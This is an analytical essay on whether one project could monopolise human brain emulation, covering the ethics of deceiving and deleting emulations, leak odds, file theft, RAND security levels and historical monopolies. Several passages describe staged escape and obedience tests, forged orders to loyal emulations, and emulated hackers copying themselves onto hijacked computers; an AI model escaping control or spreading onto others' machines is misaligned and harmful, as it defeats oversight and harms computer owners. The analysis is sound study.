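The owner can investigate a volunteer for years before scanning her, but this is useful only if the emulation resembles her. Errors in the learning rules could make the emulation less patient or less attached to the project. Frequent restarts would also help with this, because they leave less time for errors to build up. Investigation is less useful if the first emulation combines data from many brains, because there is no single person to investigate.

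In a passage from *Ethics of brain emulations* that BioEdge quotes, Sandberg (2014) argues that if it is wrong to end a human patient's life, it is also wrong to switch off a failed emulation in a comparable condition. A project could end up with many such "patients", who would use a lot of resources with no realistic hope of a cure. On the memo's figures, each would cost $70 million per subjective year to run. Storing them would be far cheaper, but Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports that it is uncertain whether researchers may store a damaged emulation while they try to make a better one.

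The owner controls every channel between the emulations and the outside world. This makes staged tests possible and keeps unhappy emulations from seeking help, but it also means that the emulations know their owner only through the messages they receive. An insider who takes over the console and forges the owner's orders therefore gets a loyal workforce. The emulations may suspect that the orders are a test, but if it seems to be a test of obedience, they have another reason to comply. Constant testing could also lead emulations to assume that nothing they see is real. They may then carry out a legitimate but dangerous order without the caution they would show if they believed that people could get hurt.

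### If the emulations are people

Sandberg thinks we should treat emulations well even if we doubt that they feel anything, because it is better to assume that they do. But Shulman's method depends on deceiving, confining and deleting emulations.

Bradley and Saad examine this conflict through a fictional company that builds an emulation called Emma from the scans of thousands of volunteers. The company makes her think she has escaped and gives her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. If she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. It also returns her to her most productive states. She does paperwork best when she believes she has just had a nap and come back from a nice holiday.

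They argue that the company plausibly wrongs Emma in ten ways: creating her for the wrong reasons, destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, spying on her, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political voice. They don't present Emma as a forecast. One stage of her testing lasts about ten million subjective years, which would cost some $700 trillion at the memo's prices. The first holder would have to work on a much smaller scale, but it could commit most of the same wrongs.

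Bradley and Saad argue that a good life afterwards wouldn't undo these wrongs, because a later benefit doesn't erase an earlier injury, and a pleasant life for one copy does nothing for another that the company has already deleted. They also don't think the company can solve the problem by training Emma to agree, because she couldn't consent to the process that produced her consent or give informed consent to tests that work only if she doesn't know about them.

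Shulman's volunteer is in a better position than Emma. Before the scan she is an ordinary adult, who can agree to be deceived without knowing which situations will be fake, as people do in some psychology experiments. Her consent might cover the first copies, but it is less clear that she can consent for a copy that has lived for a month and no longer wants to die. Participants in medical research can normally withdraw at any time, but a holder that gave its emulations this right would lose the power to delete them on schedule.

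The objection remains even if we are uncertain whether emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50% or more. They think it unreasonable, on current evidence, to put the chance that her interests matter as much as an ordinary human's below 1%. If the holder deletes the copy after each of its 26,000 tests, and each deletion has a 1% chance of being as bad as killing a person, the expected harm is equivalent to 260 deaths. Someone who shares Parfit's view would count far fewer, because almost everything about the copy survives in the saved state, but any suffering during the tests would still matter.

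Chomanski argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) that the vulnerability of emulated people depends more on institutional design than on individual ethics. Under a monopoly, the owner would be the emulations' employer, landlord and police, and nobody else could hear their complaints. An outside inspector who could speak to them privately would offer some protection, but would end the owner's exclusive access.

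The holder might answer that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations worse if it got there first. Bradley and Saad reply that every company can say the same about the others, and that this reasoning helps create the race that companies use as an excuse. They think the leading project has a special duty not to contribute to it. If the project accepted that duty, it would have to use part of its lead to find out which tests its emulations could fairly consent to.

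## Could the project keep its methods secret and its files unstolen?

Even if all its emulations are loyal, a project can lose its monopoly if a scientist reveals its methods or a thief copies its files. Until the first emulation works, the main danger is that the methods leak. After that, the project must also protect the emulation file, because anyone who copies it and can run it gets the same skilled worker. Nobody has ever had to guard such a file, so the evidence consists of forum arguments, experts' judgements about security at AI companies, and calculations.

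### The case against a leakproof project

A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum gives the fullest argument that a secret emulation project would leak. Its author opposes emulation research because of what it might do for AI, but the argument also applies to whether one project could keep a monopoly.

The author starts from the claim that nobody will produce a whole brain emulation in one step. Some types of brain cell are rarer than others, some regions are harder to reach, and processes take anywhere from milliseconds to days. Researchers will therefore master the easy parts long before the hard ones, and in the meantime they will have partial brain emulations. The author uses this term broadly enough to include a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron, although such a model can't speak or think.

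AI developers would want these parts, and they could use them sooner than the project could. The project needs to get almost everything right before it can emulate a person. An AI company could take one learning rule from the brain and train a network to make up for whatever is missing, because it doesn't need the result to be human.

The author argues that the project couldn't keep the parts to itself for the many years it would take to finish. People change jobs and take their skills with them, and tools spread. Rivals benefit even from hearing that something works, because they then know it is worth trying. The author concludes that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and that a project that makes progress will most likely end up in that range. A would-be monopolist's own discoveries might therefore help an AI company overtake it.

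Some commercial evidence suggests that investors want AI that draws on how the brain works. Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, reports that the deal valued Flourish at $2.5 billion and that Alphabet's venture arm took part. Flourish hopes to cut AI's power use by more than a factor of ten and plans to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices. But these investors have paid for a search that may take five years, so we can't infer from the deal whether parts of the brain would improve AI.

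The essay concedes that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, but attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress. The LessWrong memo behind the earlier cost estimates calculates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by an expected one day or so. Both could be right, because the memo's figure is an average over research that mostly fails, while the essay is about a project that gets close to success.

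### Could the project copy brains without understanding them?

A project that copied brains without understanding how they work might have few secrets to reveal. One commenter on the essay noted that researchers can already see every activation inside an AI model, yet this hasn't brought them closer to a theory of intelligence. A neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain might be just as hard to learn from. The author replied that a rival could use the copy without learning anything from it, by enlarging an emulated mouse's cortex and training the result like any other network.

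The author also doubts that a project could succeed by blind copying. The project would have to test its draft models on small pieces of brain, and a method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. Another commenter compares the problem to simulating the 1972 video game Pong one transistor at a time, which he says is too slow for real-time play even on the fastest modern computer. He infers that builders have to understand the logic of what they copy. That inference seems too strong. By the memo's figures, existing chips could run a brain at the level of neurons and synapses, without most of the molecular detail. Somebody would still have to work out which details can safely be omitted.

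With blind copying, the project would worry less about employees revealing its methods and more about theft. Employees who don't know why the model works can't explain it to outsiders, but the files still contain everything that makes it work.

The essay's author lists several ways the argument could fail:

- An emulation that can't learn might be easy to build and still useful. The author doubts this, because a person who stays accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as today's language models.
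- Mapping brains might reveal little about how they learn. A commenter who works on AI safety defends this view, since a wiring map is a snapshot and researchers have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex.
- Partial brain emulations might be less useful to AI developers than the author thinks.
- Flourish, or a similar group called Astera Neuro, might find the brain's learning algorithm first. An emulation project would then have little left to leak, and it could finish quickly by scanning a brain and filling in the remaining details.

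In the last case, other organisations would already have the hardest ingredient, so the project would have less to keep secret, but monopoly would be harder. Its lead would then depend on its scanning plant and its files.

### How long does the secret have to last?

Whether a secret survives depends largely on how many people know it and for how long. Suppose each person who knows it has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking it, by accident or on purpose. This rate is invented, but low enough to be generous to the project. If people leak independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.999^(number of people × number of years).

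| People who know the secret | No leak in 1 year | No leak in 5 years | No leak in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 100 | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 14% | less than 0.01% | practically zero |

Schons's optimistic timetable puts the first human emulation about 20 years away. A secret project with hundreds of informed scientists would almost certainly leak in that time. If advanced AI does most of the research, the work might take 7 to 20 months and involve far fewer people, so the project could plausibly stay secret.

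But in that case AI developers would have less use for parts of a brain, because their systems would already outperform people. The essay's argument is therefore strongest if emulation comes before advanced AI, which is also when a monopoly on emulation would be most valuable.

The project could limit what each person knows. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, calls this the central principle for protecting research methods. The study draws on consultations with 20 experts about how AI companies could guard their techniques. Unlike a trained model, which a company can keep on a few servers, a technique is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some of the most valuable ideas in AI are short enough for someone to overhear on a phone call.

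Some of this division would be easy for an emulation project, because most of the 1,000 to 2,000 people who process tissue wouldn't need to know how the functional model works. The model may also be harder to pass on in conversation than an AI technique. A scientist could describe the form of a learning rule in a few minutes, but she couldn't recite the measured values for every type of neuron.

Other parts of the work are hard to separate. The scan must record whatever the functional model needs, so somebody has to tell the laboratory which molecules to stain. That list would give a neuroscientist there a good idea of what the modellers had discovered. When the first emulated mouse behaves strangely, the scanning, modelling and computing teams will also have to share details of their work to find out which team made the mistake.

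Secrecy also slows the work. If these restrictions stretch a four-year project to five years, the project could lose its entire lead.

### What a thief would need

In the earlier example, a technician at the invented company Calder sold a volunteer's saved state to buyers who couldn't run it. To turn it into a working emulation, they would need four things.

| Ingredient | How much of it | What it is worth alone |
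|---|---|---|
| Saved state | 3 to 5 petabytes | Nothing until the buyer has the rest |
| Functional model | Probably small enough for one disk | Lets the buyer run its own scans |
| Running code | Probably small enough for one disk | Saves the buyer months or years of engineering |
| Hardware | About 20,000 H100-equivalents | Useful for AI in any case |

The functional model is the most valuable of these to a rival with a scanning plant. A stolen saved state gives the rival copies of one person, whom Calder chose for her loyalty to Calder. With the functional model, the rival can emulate people it chooses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI between stealing a trained model, which the thief can use at once, and stealing a technique, which the thief can apply to every model they build later.

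The saved state is much harder to move. The memo gives 3 to 5 petabytes for the state of all the synapses, although the memory of its 10,000 to 40,000 chips adds up to only 0.8 to 3.2 petabytes. At 10 gigabits a second, sending 3 petabytes would take 28 days, and sending 5 petabytes would take 46. An AI model that runs on 16 H100s has to fit into their 1.3 terabytes of memory, so a thief could send it over the same connection within 17 minutes.

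This gives Calder a simple defence. If it limits all outgoing traffic to 100 megabits a second, sending out 3 petabytes would take nearly eight years. Its emulations could still send plenty of text, designs and video. Calder would have years to notice the theft, if it checks what is using the connection.

A thief inside the building could carry the data out on disks instead of sending it over the connection. Three to five petabytes fits on 150 to 250 disks of 20 terabytes each, which would fit in a van. The raw images of the brain are too large to steal this way. Even compressed a hundredfold, they fill 10 exabytes, which would take half a million disks to store or about 250 years to send at 10 gigabits a second.

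An emulation's size protects the first copy better than later ones. A thief who already has a volunteer's original state, and wants the version that has since studied for a month, needs to steal only the changes. If 1% of the synapses have changed noticeably, those changes take up 30 to 50 terabytes, which fit on two or three disks. Calder needs backups in case of a fire, but each one gives thieves another complete copy to steal, in another place.

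The protection could disappear if Calder succeeds in making emulations cheaper. If distillation shrinks the memory 300 to 1,000 times, as it might shrink the computing, an emulation would run on 20 to 70 chips and take up 2 to 6 terabytes. It would then fit on one disk or take 20 to 75 minutes to send, so a holder that distils its emulations to make them profitable would also make them easy to steal.

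### Does a thief without a data centre gain anything?

A thief with only the disks and a few ordinary computers would gain almost nothing at first, even with the functional model and the code. If each neuron fires once a second, the computers must read every synapse about once to simulate one second. Two hundred disks that each read 250 megabytes a second need 17 hours to read 3 petabytes, so a minute of thought would take six weeks. Even with drives a hundred times as fast, the emulation would run 600 times slower than a living person.

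Renting the chips is a better option. 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or just under $1 million a day. At five times human speed, the emulation would experience five days in that time, enough to question her at length. If she is one of Calder's engineers, she remembers how Calder makes emulations, so the thief also gets much of the method.

She may refuse to help, since Calder chose her for loyalty. But the thief now controls everything she sees, and can tell her that she is still at Calder and that a manager needs a summary of her work. If she becomes suspicious, the thief can restart her from the saved state. An emulation that follows Calder's orders without question might be easier to deceive than a rebellious one.

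The thief would still have to find someone willing to rent out 20,000 linked chips without asking what they are for. This should stop most criminals, but not a large state or a leading AI company, which would already have the chips. A criminal could sell the file to one of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that thieves might likewise sell an AI technique they can't use themselves.

A thief could also wait for computing to get cheaper. If its price halves every two years, an hour of the emulation's time would fall from $40,000 to $1,250 in ten years. The disks would still be valuable as a source of labour, although the engineer's knowledge of Calder's methods would be ten years out of date. Calder's monopoly might therefore seem secure for years after the theft that eventually ends it.

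### If computing time can be stolen

Eckersley and Sandberg ask whether thieves can steal computing time. The question becomes pressing once someone has stolen an emulation's saved state. A thief who has to pay for computing can run only as many emulations as they can afford, but one who can steal it could turn the file into a large workforce at other people's expense.

The danger from an emulated hacker who breaks into computers to run more copies of herself depends on how many chips each copy needs. Let k be the number of extra copies each one can start on captured machines before defenders shut it down. The group dies out if k is below 1, but if k is 2, one copy becomes about a thousand after ten rounds.

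If each emulation needs 20,000 linked chips, k is probably close to zero, because she would have to hijack a whole data centre for each copy. If each needs only 20 to 70 chips, an ordinary company's machines might be enough. Eckersley and Sandberg's worry would then apply fully, to both runaway emulations and human thieves.

Calder can't guarantee its monopoly by securing its own building, because it can't secure everybody else's computers. If those are easy to hijack, one stolen distilled emulation would be enough to end the monopoly. Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on whether development should be open or closed also depends on how secure computers are.

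### RAND's five levels

AI companies have a similar problem with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND says that stealing the weights gives direct access to the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. Its 2024 report defined five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker. Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote that report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six for research methods, mostly because people can talk about a method or let someone see it on a screen. They also worked out what each security level would require for protecting methods.

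| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Resources for one operation | Examples of protection for methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic login and device security |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Sharing only with teams that need to know |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff |
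| 4 | Leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | Shielded rooms, travel rules, two-person access |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Isolated sites, government-style vetting, staff living on site |

Level 3 includes insiders because they already have access, even though they usually have far less money than a crime syndicate. RAND promises less at level 5 than at the other levels, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most attacks at that level.

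A successful emulation project would probably need level 5 security. A state that wanted its own emulations would have to spend $4 billion to $100 billion on its first human scan, plus the cost of working out the functional model. Stealing both a saved state and the model in a $1 billion operation would be much cheaper. The leading states could also try many less expensive operations first, since RAND estimates that they can run more than 100 at level 4 every year.

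The isolated sites alone could take years to build and approve, while the project's lead might last 5 to 20 months. The project therefore has to start building them long before it knows whether emulation will work. It also has to persuade scientists to accept them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts from the intelligence world considered measures such as shielded rooms essential against hostile states, while some with a background in ordinary computer security doubted they were worth the cost.

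A private company might not be able to reach levels 4 and 5 without a government's help, and to get that help it would have to tell the government what it is protecting. The officials who vet its staff and approve its buildings could later demand access to the emulations, so the company may lose its independence from that government in return for strong protection against foreign states.

### How close are today's laboratories?

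AI laboratories appear to be well short of this, although the evidence comes from informed guesses rather than inspections. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. She added that none of this is public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most leading developers may already have many of the protections in levels 1 and 2, and could begin on level 3 now.

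The industry is still writing the requirements for level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first version of a standard for AI data centres that keeps researchers as productive as possible.

If Thiergart is right, a state agency with $10 million and a year to spend would have a good chance of stealing from most AI laboratories. An emulation project with the same security would be somewhat safer because a saved state of 3 petabytes is more than 2,000 times as large as the AI model compared earlier, but size wouldn't protect its functional model or its code.

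### The people who already know

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered human sources the most serious threat. These include employees who take bribes and those who say too much at a conference or a party.

Emulations could make this problem much smaller. Level 5 staff rules would be miserable for a human scientist, who might have to live on site, give up most travel and discuss her work only in approved rooms, but an emulation lives this way by default. The holder could also give a copy a secret, let it finish the job and then delete it so that the secret goes no further, whereas a human can't be made to forget. If only 20 humans still knew the methods, the secret would have a two-in-three chance of lasting 20 years at the rate in the earlier example.

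But that calculation counts only current staff. People replaced by emulations would leave with detailed knowledge of the most valuable technology in the world, and many might be angry at losing their jobs to copies of a colleague. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees among the risks that even the least capable attackers could exploit. The holder could keep paying them, but would have to do so for as long as it wanted to keep its monopoly.

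## How long have earlier technology monopolies lasted?

Nobody has held a monopoly on emulation, so the closest evidence is how long governments and companies kept other technologies to themselves. Of the four monopolies described here, three ended within six years and one continues. Each relied on a different kind of protection, so how they ended is more informative than their average length.

### The atomic bomb

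The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, just over 49 months later. The Manhattan Project, which the Americans ran with British and Canadian help, had taken three and a half years. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them builders and plant operators. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, notes that no other country has built a bomb faster.

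The Americans expected a longer lead. In autumn 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and knew more of its secrets than anyone, gave estimates between 5 and 20 years. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years, and in September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Groves was right that getting uranium and rebuilding ruined industry would delay the Soviets more than the physics would. But he hadn't allowed for Stalin's ability to sacrifice civilian needs and seize factories from eastern Europe. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. An emulation project could make the same mistake, since its staff would remember the difficulties they had overcome and know little about how determined their rivals were.

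Groves also controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, which slowed the Soviets. But hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war, when its main use was as a yellow pigment, and prospectors later found it was reasonably plentiful. A project that buys up the components for fast microscopes could delay its rivals in the same way, but only until somebody else starts making them.

Atomic secrets leaked before there was a bomb to monopolise. Within days of Britain's decision to research a bomb in 1941, an informant had told the Soviets about it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. Another spy, Oscar Seborer, passed on information about the American design between 1944 and 1946. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that historians identified him only 70 years after the first Soviet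 atomic test.

How much time the spies saved is uncertain. Babel's *The first nuclear bomb of the USSR was a copy* credits the physicist Klaus Fuchs alone with saving at least three years. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a company blog post, says historians credit atomic espionage with saving one to two. By these figures, the monopoly would have lasted between five and a little over seven years without spies. The lower end fits Gordin's account better, because spies could deliver drawings but not uranium.

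The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it didn't use its lead to stop the Soviet programme. Bostrom recalls in *Superintelligence* that Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both argued for threatening or launching a first strike. The United States instead offered international control of atomic energy, which Stalin refused. It isn't clear that force would have worked, since the Americans had few bombs in the late 1940s and slow aircraft to carry them. The monopoly didn't produce a singleton because the United States was unwilling to attack and perhaps unable to win.

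The Americans learned that their nuclear monopoly was over when one of their aircraft collected radioactive debris on a filter. Soviet statements would have misled them, because the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, hinted in November 1947 that the secret of the atomic bomb was out, nearly two years before the first Soviet test, and Moscow did not announce the test when it succeeded. An emulation running in a foreign data centre would leave no debris, so a monopoly holder might not realise it had a rival until long after one appeared.

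### Public-key cryptography

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to share a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes that need. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key that unlocks it. Much of the internet's security now depends on this.

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, was the first to discover public-key cryptography. James Ellis argued in a classified report of January 1970 that it was possible, Clifford Cocks described a practical method in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* matches Cocks's method to what is now called RSA and Williamson's to the Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published their method in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published RSA in 1978.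 According to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a profile on an American government website, Diffie and Hellman didn't know about the British work, which GCHQ disclosed only in 1997.

GCHQ therefore kept its secret for 27 years, but outsiders had the basic idea after about six. Its lead was four to five years on RSA and about two on the Diffie–Hellman method. The academics did not need to steal anything to catch up. They made the two practical discoveries in the opposite order from GCHQ, which fits independent work better than a leak.

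The GCHQ effort was tiny, with only three named inventors, and the agency seems to have gained little from it. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* says GCHQ reportedly hesitated to use the method because it wasn't sure the method was foolproof. Williamson's paper, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, says the system is secure only if nobody discovers a good way to solve the eavesdropper's problem. The obvious way to gain confidence in such a method is to let many outsiders attack it, which GCHQ couldn't do without revealing it. A secret emulation project would have a milder version of this problem. It could test its learning rules by checking whether the emulation behaved normally, but it couldn't ask outside neuroscientists what it had missed.

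### Celera and the human genome

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter launched a company, Celera, to sequence the genome within three years and sell access to the data. The public project responded by moving its deadline up to 2003 and promising an early draft. An anonymous web page, *Celera Genomics HGP* (2007), puts Celera's budget at $300 million and the public project's at roughly $3 billion. These figures are at best approximate.

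The public laboratories had to post each sequence online within 24 hours (Williams 2012, *Intellectual property rights and innovation*), so Celera could use everything they produced, while they could not freely use Celera's data. Venter told Congress that Celera's own data covered 81% of the genome in January 2000, and that adding the public data raised this to 90% (Venter 2000, *Prepared Statement of J. Craig Venter*).

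Even with that help, when both sides published drafts in February 2001, Celera had only 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced, about 6% of the genes in Williams's data. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Drug companies were paying Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year at the time, even though they knew the data would soon be free. Venter explained, "They didn't want to wait for it." A short lead can evidently be worth a lot of money to customers who are competing with each other.

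Celera also had to show people its data without losing control of it. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data*, academics could download up to a million base pairs (the letters of DNA) per week for free. At that rate, downloading the whole genome would have taken 56 years. Anyone who promised not to sell or pass on the data could also get it on a free DVD, so in practice Celera relied on contracts and courts. This might work when the customers are universities and drug firms, but a foreign intelligence service would ignore the contract.

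Williams used the case to measure how exclusivity affects other people's research and product development. Genes that Celera held attracted less research afterwards, but the public project may simply have sequenced the most promising genes first. She therefore compared Celera's genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. She found no sign in earlier publications that either group was more promising, so the extra year under Celera's control was close to a natural experiment. Across her tests, exclusivity reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%. When her data ended in 2009, scientists still knew less about the effects of the genes released in 2003 than of those released in 2002. A project that kept emulation to itself would probably also slow research by outsiders who might have found better uses for it.

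At its peak, Celera's subscription service had about 25 companies and 200 academic institutions as subscribers. It made hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Agres in *Dueling Databases*, but Celera closed it in 2005 and gave the data away. Biotechnology shares had lost over $50 billion in two days in March 2000, after President Clinton and Prime Minister Blair restated the public project's policy of openness. Venter told Congress that their statement had not harmed Celera's plans.

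### ASML's lithography machines

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on the most advanced computer chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the machines, although how they work is broadly publicly known. A laser hits tiny droplets of tin tens of thousands of times a second to produce the light, and extremely precise mirrors direct it, because ordinary lenses would absorb it.

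The difficulty is making all of this work reliably in a factory. Low, Turner and Dean report in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026) that each machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, but chipmakers didn't begin commercial production with them until 2019. Its monopoly is therefore seven years old counting from commercial use, or twenty counting from the first tools.

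ASML's monopoly on EUV machines looks secure for now. *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) describes a $13 billion quarter and customers who want to place orders as far ahead as 2030. Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked a sale of EUV machines to China in 2019, and export controls have kept the machines out since.

China is trying to build its own EUV lithography machine. A team including former ASML engineers completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in the Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. The prototype generates EUV light but has not produced a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt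 that China will have a commercially viable machine within a decade. Low and colleagues suggest the late 2030s as a starting point for forecasts of large-scale use.

These dates may all be right, since a machine that makes a few chips under controlled conditions is much easier to build than one that a factory can rely on. In autumn 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed a light source that it says produces 15 watts, while commercial machines need about 500. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that ASML's demonstration equipment had about 10 watts in 2007, twelve years before commercial production, and the same interval would take Langdao to 2038. Langdao may be further behind than this comparison suggests, because it seems to measure the light at its source, before the losses on the way to the chip. But it could also move faster than ASML did,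 because ASML has already shown which approach works.

If Low and colleagues are right, ASML will have had the commercial market to itself for almost twenty years. The former employees in Shenzhen show that people can take know-how with them when they leave. But it took many companies to turn that know-how into a product, and a rival can't hire the staff at all of them.

ASML's monopoly is also vulnerable because it depends on other companies and governments. *Chip Wars Update*, a commentary by kdwalmsley, describes Chinese export controls on a German firm that uses Chinese rare earths to make coating materials for ASML. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would further restrict sales of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines to China, which accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales. ASML's finance chief thinks the law would speed up Chinese competition, according to *ASML calls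 US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). He has an interest in saying so, but *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) also reports that Chinese DUV machines endanger ASML's dominance only if the United States steps in. On 30 November 2026 the EU's trade commissioner objected to the bill, which Congress could still pass in December, according to *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (finanzen.at, 2026).

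ASML has only the first of the four kinds of exclusivity, exclusive production. It sells its machines, and its customers run them. This probably helps explain why its monopoly has lasted, since most countries with advanced chip factories can buy what they need and have no reason to spend twenty years copying the machines. If an emulation project refused to sell, every other major power would have a reason to copy its technology.

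### Bostrom's six races

*Superintelligence* lists six military and space technologies and the approximate gap between the first country to master each one and the second.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
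| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. Three gaps were four months or less and three were three years or more, so none was close to the average of about 26 months. The earlier estimate of 5 to 20 months for emulation, which assumes that advanced AI does the research, falls between these two groups.

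The length of the fusion bomb monopoly depends on what counts as a fusion bomb. The Soviets tested a bomb that used some fusion in 1953, about nine months after the Americans, but the 36-month figure runs to 1955, when they tested a true two-stage design. Gordin similarly complains that forecasters in the 1940s rarely said whether they meant a first test or a usable stockpile. A second emulation project could produce its first slow copy years before its first useful workforce.

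Nobody could calculate a probability from the four cases or these six races. All six races involve the same two superpowers within thirty years, and the fission bomb appears in both sets. People also remember long or dramatic monopolies and forget the many inventions that two groups made at almost the same time, which makes leads look longer than they usually are. Leads could also look shorter than they are, because a government may still be hiding a successful monopoly, and GCHQ's is on the list only because it was disclosed in 1997.

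### Which case does emulation resemble?

The functional model is most like public-key cryptography, because several groups could discover it independently. But fewer people could repeat the work, since finding the rules of learning may take millions of measurements on living neurons, while GCHQ's mathematicians needed little more than paper. On this comparison alone, a lead of two to six years would be unsurprising, though a rival with automated researchers could catch up much faster.

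Celera's experience applies only partly to brain scans. A closed project can use today's public maps of fly brains and add to them in private, as Celera could with the public genome. But the public project destroyed Celera's advantage by sequencing the same genes, whereas nobody else can scan Calder's best engineer once the scan has destroyed her brain. A rival can only scan an equally good engineer of its own, so a particular scan is easy to keep exclusive but does little to block competitors.

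A monopoly on scanning plants could be short or long. If money and staff are enough to build a plant, a determined state will do what Stalin did and have one within a few years. If a plant needs parts that only one or two companies can make, those companies could have a monopoly like ASML's. The LessWrong memo's optimism about making the microscopes suggests a short monopoly, but ASML took 13 years to get from its first tools to commercial production.

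Computing depends directly on ASML. Without ASML's EUV machines, China can't effectively make chips beyond the generation that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC introduced in 2018. If an emulation still needs 20,000 advanced chips, an American holder would have some protection from a Chinese rival without doing anything itself. But the rival could use a larger number of older chips or run fewer emulations.

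None of the four cases has a good equivalent of the saved state, but Bostrom's account of silk comes close. China kept silk-making to itself for over two thousand years and made it punishable by death to reveal the technique or export silkworm eggs. Around AD 300, a Japanese expedition captured some eggs and four Chinese girls, whom it forced to explain how to use the eggs. The expedition thus gained both a supply that could multiply and the know-how to use it. A saved state of one of Calder's engineers would give both advantages to a thief with the right software and computers, because it could be copied and would contain the engineer's know-how.

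The largest difference is that none of these earlier technologies, including atomic bombs and EUV machines, could do further research for its owner. The historical gaps therefore measure how long rivals took to match the first success of a leader that could advance only as fast as its human staff. Emulated researchers might let a holder get much further ahead in the same number of months, if it could afford enough of them. They would do the same for anyone who stole them, whereas Stalin still had to find physicists to build the bomb after his spies brought him drawings of it.

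## Would one holder be safer than several?

The United States didn't use its four years as the only nuclear power to rule the world, but the first holder of emulation might be less restrained. Some writers still think a single holder would be safer, because a project without rivals could take its time and wouldn't have to get as much work as possible out of its emulations. Others fear that a few people with a loyal emulated workforce could take power and keep it permanently. Both sides rely mostly on argument, along with one mathematical model of a race and the short history of totalitarian states.

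### Speed against safety

A project that wants to be first can save time by skipping precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams racing to build AI, and says the model also applies to other technologies where being first gives a large advantage.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility towards the rival. At e = 0 it values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

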